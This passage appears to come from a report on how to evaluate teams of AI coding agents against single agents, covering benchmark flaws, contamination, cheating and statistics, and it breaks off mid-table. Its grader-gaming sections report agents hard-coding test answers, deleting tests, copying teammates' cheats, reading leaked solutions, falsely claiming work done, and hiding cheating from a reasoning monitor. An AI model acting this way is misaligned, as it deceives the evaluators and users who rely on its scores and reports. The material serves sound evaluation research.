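To find out what successful teams do, Li and colleagues examined 131 pairs of runs in which the team did better than the single agent. In each pair, the team passed more tests, solved a task that the single agent didn't, or finished sooner by at least 20% and at least one minute without a lower test pass rate. They describe three recurring situations.

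In the first, sub-agents do complementary work. When a team rebuilt the justext library in Kimi Code, the lead agent wrote the core text-extraction algorithm and eight sub-agents handled the surrounding files and checks. The team and the single agent both passed every test, but the team took 468 seconds and the single agent took 734.

Sub-agents can also make alternative attempts at the same job. In Codex, a lead agent and a sub-agent each built a replacement for Halite, a game environment. The lead agent kept its own communication code, which was better, and adopted the sub-agent's handling of the map. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests. The single agent's program didn't build and passed none.

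The third benefit is independent checking. In a set of security exercises, a Codex sub-agent noticed that an attack on digital signatures had to work with a particular elliptic curve. The lead agent used this to generalize its version of the attack. The team's finished work passed all checks, while the single agent's failed.

These cases show that sub-agents can help in each of these ways, but not how often they do. Li and colleagues selected the pairs because the team had won, and some of those wins must have been luck. In the Halite comparison, for example, the single-agent run happened to end with a broken build. A second single-agent run would also have provided an alternative attempt, and it might have worked. To measure the value of independent checking, an evaluator would also need to count the runs in which sub-agents checked the work and found nothing useful.

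### CooperBench: two agents, two features

In the product runs, a bad result can come from the division of the work or from what happens afterwards. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the division in advance. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two new features in a real open-source project. In the team condition, two agents build one feature each, working in separate containers. They can message each other but can't see each other's code. The grader merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the comparison condition, one agent builds both features.

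The features are compatible, because for every set the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests. But the features affect overlapping code, and the separately written reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. The table gives the January 2026 success rates.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
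| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Each feature takes only about 52 changed lines on average, so one agent can easily keep track of both. The benchmark measures how much coordination hurts performance when splitting the work has little benefit. This loss isn't inevitable. In the version published in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents.

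Messages between the agents made little difference once the grader had tried to repair simple merge conflicts automatically. With only an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, but after the repair step both rates were 27.9%. The messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, but the repair step could often resolve those conflicts anyway.

Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 label the transcripts of all failed pairs. GPT-5 could label a failure as a coordination failure only if the conversation contained explicit evidence of one. Otherwise, it had to treat the failure as ordinary bad code. The two most common symptoms were duplicated work (33.2%) and incompatible designs (29.7%). Human experts independently labelled a random sample of 50 runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48. If both used the labels at the published rates, they would have agreed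 on about 23% by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.95.

The merge tool does not detect some of these failures. In one task, two agents agreed that the program should correct an image's rotation and then crop it. Both expected no conflict, and the merge produced none, but the merged function contained no rotation step.

The researchers judged the causes of the symptoms by hand in 50 failed runs. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its plan and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example when a direct question got no answer. These causes are interpretations, and their ranking could easily change in another sample of 50 runs.

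### Adding a lead agent to the pair

Neither agent in the original CooperBench is in charge. In a May 2026 follow-up, CooperBench (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in a pair where a lead agent builds one feature and then integrates the other agent's work. The two agents shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. The pair passed 61% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent and 51% for two equal agents sharing a Git repository.

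The team with a lead agent had more merge conflicts than the team of two equal agents, 79% against 56%, but passed more tasks because the lead agent resolved most of the conflicts. An evaluator who counted conflicts in the transcripts as failures would have ranked the two teams in the wrong order. The equal agents ended up with identical patches in 32% of tasks, often because they had copied from each other until only one feature was left.

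In 87% of the team's failures, no tests ran because the combined code didn't apply or couldn't load. CooperBench concludes that the bottleneck is integration rather than implementation. Integration did fail in those runs, but some of the features may also have been wrong, since no tests ran to check them.

Flaws in the benchmark cause some failures. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 183 of the 652 tasks have tests with requirements that conflict or that the agents could not have known. For example, one feature's description calls a setting `compress`, but the tests call it `compression`. This mismatch affects nine tasks. Without the 183 tasks, success rates rise to 66.3% for the single agent, 59.1% for the team of equals and 74.4% for a version of the team with a lead agent.

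The audit deserves some caution because Du and colleagues ran it while testing their own system, which beats the lead-agent team only when they exclude faulty tasks. The other three setups rank in the same order with or without the exclusions. The audit is a reason to check a task's tests before reading the transcript. An annotator looking for a coordination mistake in one of those 183 tasks may well find one, even though no team could have been sure of passing.

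### What separate workspaces change

Giving each agent its own copy of the files can stop agents from overwriting each other's work. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested this with a lead agent and several "engineers". The lead agent works out how the parts of the project depend on each other and assigns each part only after the parts it depends on are finished. Each engineer works in its own Git worktree, which is a separate working copy of the project. It tests its code there and then submits it. If the code conflicts with the main version, that engineer has to fix the conflict.

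They compared this with a team in one shared workspace, where the lead agent simply told the engineers to stay out of one another's files. The tasks were 16 Python libraries from Commit0 and 20 research papers from PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce a paper's results in code and uses a language model to grade the work. These are the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | Single agent | Team, shared workspace | Team, separate workspaces |
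|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

Separate workspaces seem to matter more on PaperBench than on Commit0. A Commit0 task starts with a skeleton of the library, so the lead agent can give each engineer different files. A PaperBench task starts with no files to divide, and the team in a shared workspace did slightly worse than the single agent.

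Geng and Neubig tested the team's gain over the single agent for significance, but not the difference between the two kinds of workspace. On Commit0, the standard error of that gain is about 2 points. If the difference between the workspaces is about as uncertain, the 3-point difference could be due to chance. The 7.8-point difference on PaperBench is harder to attribute to chance. The teams with separate workspaces also cost $8.10 per library, compared with $1.90 for the single agent, and on Commit0 they took more than twice as long.

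Separate worktrees prevent one agent from silently replacing another's file, but two agents can still design parts that don't fit together, as the CooperBench agents did in separate containers. The mismatch then appears at the merge, where it is easier to notice, or in the tests.

A team can also fail because the lead agent assigns work badly. On the simpy library, a team of four engineers with separate files passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight engineers, the lead agent gave several of them different functions in the same file, and the team passed 44.3%. In two runs on another library, minitorch, teams passed 8.7% and 34.3%. Geng and Neubig trace the difference to `autodiff.py`, a file that much of the library depends on. In the worse run, the lead agent never assigned it to anyone.

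### From labels to causes

The explanation for minitorch is plausible, but any two runs differ in many ways, and a reader who knows the scores will look for a difference that explains them. A label that records an event in a run doesn't show what the score would have been without that event.

Claude Code's attempt to rebuild tailspin, a log highlighter, shows how hard it can be to attribute a failure to delegation. The lead agent began writing the program while some sub-agents investigated ten areas of tailspin's behaviour and others criticised the findings. The investigation lasted until the deadline, and the code didn't build. Li and colleagues reasonably label this load imbalance. But Claude Code's single agents passed under 2% of the tests on ProgramBench with the same time limit, so the run would probably have failed without sub-agents too.

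Frequencies have a similar weakness, because they don't measure how much harm a pattern does. A rare pattern may ruin every run in which it occurs. Comparing the scores of runs with and without a pattern helps only if the tasks are the same, because difficulty affects both the score and the chance that the pattern occurs. The agent teams in Li and colleagues' paper started an average of 6.7 sub-agents on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. More sub-agents mean more opportunities for something to go wrong, so hard tasks could have more labelled problems and lower scores even if the problems had no effect on the scores.

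Changing one thing and rerunning the task gives much better evidence than reading transcripts. CooperBench did this on about 50 tasks, removing one feature of the team's harness at a time. With everything in place, the team passed 31 of 50 tasks. Without the shared scratchpad, it passed 15 of 46, a drop of 29 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the rules that told the agents how to coordinate, it passed 35 of 50, which is too close to 31 to show a difference. Transcripts could have suggested that the scratchpad mattered, but could not have shown how much.

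*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares three conditions in its benchmark, NP-Bench. Agents work with no coordination, with warnings when their edits collide, or with a plan that assigns simultaneous agents separate parts of the code and sets the merge order. Another intervention is to automate one step of the work. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which isn't about coding, several models did poorly at a task that required them to share information. They performed almost optimally when a program did the sharing for them, so they had done poorly because they withheld information, not because they misunderstood the task.

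The same approach would work for seqtk. An evaluator could restore the run as it stood at minute 17.5 and continue it ten times unchanged and ten times with an added sentence telling the lead agent that 22.5 minutes remain and that it must have all results by minute 35. If the second group scored clearly higher, the wrong assumption about time was causing the team to fail tests. If both groups scored about 21%, the lead agent had probably started delegating too late for the reminder to help.

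## Checking that a passing score means the work was done

Transcripts can explain why a team failed, but successful runs need checking too. The tests may have missed part of the task, or an agent may have found the answer instead of working it out. If these false passes occur at different rates for teams and single agents, they also distort the comparison between the two.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

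In August 2025, the evaluation group METR compared automatic scoring with human review in its *Research Update*. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR then read 15 submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a functional fault that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, about a third of the average time the original developers had spent on a task.

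Four passing submissions is a small sample, and METR's reviewers did not work on the projects. METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four maintainers, the people who decide which code enters a project. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

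The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. METR does not take this as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may have changed since. Acceptance rates in ordinary use are also well below benchmark scores. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 pull requests by agents, in which projects accepted 35% to 64% of them.

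### Requirements that no test checks

A weak test suite can pass a patch that doesn't do what the task asks. In one task from the DeepSWE benchmark, the tests checked that a compressed snapshot was smaller than another file, but never decompressed the snapshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a patch that cut off the end of the compressed data to make it small enough. The resulting file was unreadable, but the patch passed.

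That case comes from *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. For each run, a GPT-5.5 agent lists the requirements in the task's prompt, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then checks that the prompt requires the tested behaviour, because a reference solution also contains choices that other solutions need not copy.

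| Benchmark | Passing runs | Passing runs that violate a requirement | Success rate before and after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (coding tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon (two tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

Of the passing runs, 34.4% violated a requirement. DeepSWE accounts for most of the runs, and without it the share is 18.6%. The bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified had the lowest share of violations, probably because a small fix has fewer requirements for the tests to miss. Passing runs therefore need the most checking on tasks large enough for a team to divide.

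The DeepSWE figure conflicts with an earlier audit by Datacurve, which made the benchmark. According to Clawdbytes (2026), a news site, Datacurve had a language model judge whether each solution to 30 sampled tasks worked, and found that DeepSWE's tests accepted under 1.2% of the wrong solutions. The two audits probably applied different standards. A model judging whether a patch solves the task may overlook a rare input that breaks it, whereas Yao and colleagues searched for such inputs. Their 43.5% therefore includes some patches that most users would find acceptable and some they would not, like the unreadable snapshot.

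### Valid solutions that fail

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI gave this as one of two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never gives, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description never mentioned.

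The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for most of the remaining 19.1 points.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, of which agents and a researcher confirmed 200 as broken and panels of five engineers confirmed 249. The best model had reached 80.3%, so even if every task it failed was broken, at least 8 to 14 points of its score came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, but passing the others may require details that the prompt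 doesn't give.

Newer audits run code to support their verdicts. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. If a test looked too strict about some detail, an agent wrote another fix that followed the task description but differed from the reference fix in that detail. The tests rejected such a fix in 1,091 tasks (48%). Language models from two families still had to judge whether each fix was reasonable, and they disagreed on 128 of the tasks.

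Despite these figures, tests may wrongly reject fewer than half of all solutions, because most agents may never write the kind of fix that the tests reject. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for one issue (3.7%). In *SWE-Duel* (2026), where one agent hides a bug and another tries to repair it, two authors checked 50 failed repairs and found that three were valid (6%). To correct a score, an evaluator needs the share of submissions that the tests judged wrongly rather than the share of tasks with a flaw.

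Suppose the tests pass a share a of correct solutions and a share b of incorrect ones. If p is the true success rate, the measured rate is

q = a·p + b·(1 − p)

and so

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

Clawdbytes gives Datacurve's estimates that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions (a = 0.76) and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones (b = 0.085). With those values, the measured rate of 51.4% in the audit by Yao and colleagues would correspond to a true rate of about 64%. Their own correction puts the true rate at 36.4%, but they examined only passing runs, so their correction could only lower the rate. An audit that samples both passes and failures avoids this bias.

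Faulty tests also distort comparisons between teams and single agents. If a and b are the same for both, the formula gives a measured difference of (a − b) times the true one, so a true gain of 10 points would appear as 6.75. If the team has a higher b because its agents exploit weak tests more often, it can score higher without solving any more tasks.

### Answers from training data or the environment

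OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the task description. The model's reasoning included the fact that the developers of Django, the web framework the task came from, had added this parameter in a later version.

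To check whether other models had seen the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a separate model checked those questions in the cases of strong contamination. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

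When a team and a single agent run on the same model, they share the same training data, so contamination inflates both scores. It can also hide a difference between them. For example, Seqtk's source code is public, and a model that learned in training how it works needs sub-agents less to explore it.

An agent may also find the answer during the run. In METR's 2025 study, some agents found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. Clawdbytes reports that Datacurve caught a Claude Opus model reading the reference solution during a run on SWE-bench Pro. Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which about a third of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench involved a leaked solution.

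New, unpublished tasks prevent most of this. As Epoch AI explains, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch, never submitted the solutions to the original projects, and cut off internet access during runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. But outsiders can't audit private tests, and audits are how the faults in both SWE-bench versions were found.

When a lead agent delegates to sub-agents, an evaluator has to search every sub-agent's transcript for signs of a leak, because a sub-agent could find the original source code online and return a description of the algorithm. The lead agent's transcript would then show only a helpful report.

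### Gaming the grader

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended work. For example, a coding agent might hard-code the value a test expects or delete a failing test.

How often this happens varies a lot by model. *TensorBench* (2026) uses two language models to screen 1,393 runs for empty patches, weakened tests and new tests that check nothing. For five of its seven agents, at most 1.5% of the judged runs showed such behaviour, but the rates for the other two were 5.4% (Gemini 3.1) and 17.0% (Qwen3). The benchmark has no hidden tests, so these runs could raise the agents' pass rates directly.

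Agents in a team can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost always cheated.

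In the team conditions, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code. Most versions of the file labelled each piece of code as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it had passed the visible tests. The table combines results from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
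| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the file was still empty and gave them no example. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. An evaluator who adds such a sentence only to the team's prompt could therefore cause cheating and blame it on teamwork.

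Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than the others (44% against 2%). But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

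### What this means for a team's success rate

On Vaid's problems, a higher pass rate means more cheating. An evaluator who didn't know the tests were faulty would see single agents pass 7% of the time and agents that could see an accepted cheat pass 94% of the time, and might conclude that teamwork helps a lot.

Few benchmarks consist entirely of impossible tasks, but even a small share can distort a comparison between a single agent and a team. Suppose cheating is the only way to pass 5% of a benchmark's tasks. A single agent that cheats on 7% of those tasks gains 0.35 percentage points. A team that sees an accepted cheat on each of them and copies it 94% of the time gains 4.7 points. The team's apparent lead of about 4.4 points would be close to the largest gain that Lyu and colleagues measured on randomly drawn tasks.

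This is nearly a worst case, and there are reasons to expect less cheating in Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code. Sub-agents there usually start with an empty conversation and work on different parts of the task, whereas Vaid's agents worked on the same problem and could open a shared file of solutions. Agents that started a new problem with only another agent's notes cheated in 39% of cases if that other agent had seen an accepted cheat, and in 32% if it hadn't. Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

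Sub-agents that share a workspace can still read each other's code, and a lead agent that merges a cheat in effect accepts it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The official hidden tests can't be used this way during an evaluation without giving the agents information about the grader. Instead, the evaluator can check each merged piece of code afterwards and count how often one sub-agent repeated another's cheat.

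### Reports of work that was not done

A lead agent usually can't see its sub-agents' tool calls, so if a sub-agent falsely reports that all checks passed, the lead agent may build on faulty code.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark with simulated colleagues, provides some evidence on how reliable such reports are. A single agent joins an imaginary software company and has to build features in 101 real projects, with one assignment per project. It must gather the requirements from documents and from 26 colleagues, write the code, and finish with a handover note. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines, and agents have eight hours.

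GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new features and completed eight of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed seven. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done in its handover notes, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests.

The gap between tests passed and assignments completed doesn't come only from poor communication. When GPT-6 Astra received every requirement at the start, it passed nearly 79% of the tests but completed no more assignments than it did otherwise. As on ProgramBench, one failed test leaves an assignment incomplete, whether the agent made a small mistake or the test was unfair. Ruling out unfair tests would take an audit like OpenAI's. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap for payment integrations,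 where agents averaged 78.1% on a benchmark by the payments company Stripe, but only 29.4% of their runs passed every required check.

An agent can mislead without lying. In *WideSWE* (2026), which requires matching changes in several repositories, some agents wrote code and tests based on the same wrong assumption. The tests passed, so reporting that they did would have been accurate but misleading. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes clearer cases of false reporting, in which coding agents claimed to have completed work although their own records contradicted this.

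None of these benchmarks measures how often a sub-agent reports a check that it never ran. An evaluator can measure this by listing the checks in each report and looking for the matching commands in the sub-agent's transcript. Some checks will be missing, and others will have run and failed, or passed before a later edit broke the code. Rerunning the commands on the finished files separates these cases. Recording whether the lead agent repeated any check itself is also useful, since a false report does little harm if the lead agent catches it.

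In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), teams of agents must take a patch through a set process of reviews and approvals. The paper concludes that completing this process is weak evidence that the patch is correct.

### Code that has to be extended

Most tests examine a program once, but developers usually have to keep changing it. Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench* tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend the code it wrote earlier. For example, one problem starts with a simple code search tool and later adds more languages and automatic fixes.

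The table shows five of the 34 setups. The second column counts checkpoints whose core tests pass, and the third counts checkpoints that pass all their own tests. The fourth counts a checkpoint only if the agent also solved every earlier one in the same problem.

| Model and effort | Core tests | All tests for the checkpoint | All checkpoints so far | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 |
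| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 71.9% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 61.2% | 25.5% | 9.2% | 0.28 |

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in very complicated functions. Each function f has a mass of

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. A program with one function of 100 lines and a CC of 16, plus four functions of 25 lines and a CC of 8, has an erosion of 160 / 320, or 0.5.

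The results don't show that eroded code is harder to extend. GPT-5.4 has the lowest erosion in the table and the lowest scores. Extra effort reduced Opus 5.5's erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 but didn't improve its scores. A single failed checkpoint rules out all the later ones, so the drop between the third and fourth columns isn't proof that bad early code did damage. A better test would give agents either their own earlier code or a clean version with the same behaviour, then compare how well they extend it.

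SlopCodeBench would be a useful test for teams of agents. On delta, the team that Lyu and colleagues ran wrote 22 files and the single agent wrote one. Nobody knows which program would be easier to extend. Running the benchmark with and without sub-agents would help answer this question.

### What better checking costs

Stronger tests cost money for every run they examine. The full audit by Yao and colleagues cost about $9 per passing run on the three benchmarks for which they report costs, more than the $5.69 average for a single-agent ProgramBench run with GPT-5.6 Sol. A cheaper version audits a few runs per task and applies the tests it finds to the rest. It cost $4,037 instead of about $26,000 and caught 72.4% of the faulty runs that the full audit found. But the full audit had also rejected only 49.2% of the runs that the cheaper version rejected. The disagreement was mostly due to unclear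 prompts.

Faulty tasks are hard to repair. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs worked. It is easier to find faults before the benchmark is in use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing the benchmark with an agent that does nothing useful, much like the dummy program that Yang and colleagues used for ProgramBench. ExpertCrowd-SWE tests nearly half of its tasks more thoroughly, using patches that take a different valid approach, do only part of the work or try to fool the grader.

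Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) tries to avoid overly strict tests by having an agent follow expert instructions to adapt them to each submitted solution. This allows tasks to leave the design open. But two solutions no longer face exactly the same tests, so differences in grading could look like differences between a team and a single agent.

Human review takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI's two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual task reviews. Reviewing a sample takes less time but is less precise. The three valid repairs among 50 in SWE-Duel, for example, are consistent with a true rate from 2% to 16%. Human reviewers also make inconsistent decisions, as METR's maintainers did when they turned down a third of the human patches. To compare a team with a single agent, reviewers should see equal numbers of passes and failures from both, without knowing which is which.

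A language model can review far more runs, but it may be too generous. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of office work, found that its judge's errors on reviewed runs were lenient, so the benchmark's pass rates may be too high. Evaluators can choose between such methods by measuring each one's errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting how many incorrect patches a check catches and how many correct ones it keeps, along with the undecided cases and the cost.

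When reviewers confirm reward hacking, the simplest penalty is to count the run as a failure. A wrong accusation then takes points from an agent that didn't cheat. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the automatic detector's flags were wrong, so language models had to check them without knowing which condition each submission came from. In the next six experiments, at most 0.6% of the revised detector's flags were wrong. This accuracy depended on knowing which test was faulty, which isn't known for ordinary tasks.

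Penalising cheating during training can also teach a model to hide it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Counting a hacked run as a failure in an evaluation doesn't by itself change the model. But if a developer also trains on the detector's results, a falling detection rate may mean that the model has learned to hide its cheating, and the evaluator will need a different detector to check.

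## How many tasks and repeated runs a result needs

Even when the tests are fair and no agent cheats, a team can beat a single agent by luck. Most gains that evaluators report for teams are a few points on 30 to 50 tasks, and rerunning the same experiment can change a gain by that many points.

### Two sources of chance

A team's score depends partly on which tasks are chosen. If 30 tasks from a benchmark of 200 happen to include many that divide well, a team of agents will score higher on them than on the other 170. Scores also vary between runs of the same task. Models generate text partly at random, so an agent may find a good design on one attempt and miss it on the next.

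Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Let x be an agent's long-run average score on a task, and σ² the variance of its scores around that average when it repeats the task. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, tasks are pass-or-fail and their success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

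Running both setups on the same tasks reduces the first kind of chance, because a hard task lowers both scores and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. In the per-task scores that Lyu and colleagues publish for GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 ProgramBench tasks, the standard error of the team's gain (its typical distance from the true value) is 2.2 points. If the team and the single agent had attempted different tasks of the same kind, it would have been about 5.5 points, and the experiment would have needed about six times as many tasks for the same precision. Some chance remains because tasks also differ in how much they benefit from a team.

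### How much identical runs differ

Scores from identical runs on those 30 tasks differed by about 7 points on average, but the median difference for the single agent was 2.6 points, so most scores repeat fairly closely and a few change a lot. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the team scored higher than the single agent in one repetition of the comparison and lower in the other.

| Team's gain over the single agent, in points | First repetition | Second repetition |
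|---|---|---|
| quinn | +1.0 | +28.4 |
| ripsecrets | +2.6 | −15.7 |
| Average of all 30 tasks | +3.1 | +1.2 |

The repetitions weren't quite identical, because in the first one the sub-agents ran at low reasoning effort on half of the tasks. Still, anyone who saw only one repetition could easily have come up with a convincing explanation for the result on quinn or ripsecrets.

A single task can also move the average. In the second repetition, the team scored 50 points less than the single agent on errcheck, and without that task the average gain would have been 3.0 points instead of 1.2. Hush, which supplied more than half of the team's average gain with GPT-6.1 Sol, may be a similar case. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% on it as a single agent, so the newer model's 13.0% looks like one bad run. A rerun could confirm that, but rerunning only the surprising results would introduce bias.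 It is better to repeat every task in both arms and report the median gain beside the average.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured rerun noise on a much larger scale in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

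Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not make runs identical. In two runs at that setting, the model's first 93 tokens were the same. The model then searched a single file in one run and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

A few repeats may not be enough to rank two agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts late flights. A typical pairing's results varied more from run to run than the six pairings' averages differed from one another. In comparisons of two pairings with three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably on this task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

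Li and colleagues ran each setup once per task because of the cost. They argue that randomness probably doesn't change their overall trends, since Codex's single-agent results on LoopsBench are close to those in the benchmark's own paper. That somewhat supports the averages, but it doesn't make the result on any individual task reliable.

### From a published interval to a number of tasks

An evaluator can use an earlier experiment to estimate how many tasks a new one needs. Vals AI reports that GPT-6 Sol's medium-effort team gained 7.3 points on 50 web applications, with a 95% interval from +2.3 to +12.4. Half the width of that interval is

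(12.4 − 2.3) / 2 = 5.05 points

With 50 applications, a 95% interval extends 2.01 standard errors to each side, so the standard error is 5.05 / 2.01 = 2.51 points. Multiplying by the square root of the number of applications gives the standard deviation of the gain from one application to another:

2.51 × √50 ≈ 17.8 points

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a true gain of 3 points. Two more choices are needed: a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, which corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, and an 80% chance of finding the gain if it exists (the experiment's power), which adds 0.84. The number of tasks is then

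n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 17.8² / 3² ≈ 275

The calculation assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones, that they are independent of each other, that gains vary as much when the average gain is smaller, and that each arm again has one run per task. The standard deviation is the least reliable input, because the other comparisons by Vals AI and the per-task scores from Lyu and colleagues give quite different values.

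| Comparison of team and single agent | Tasks used | Standard deviation of the gain | Tasks needed to detect 3 points | Gain detectable with the tasks used |
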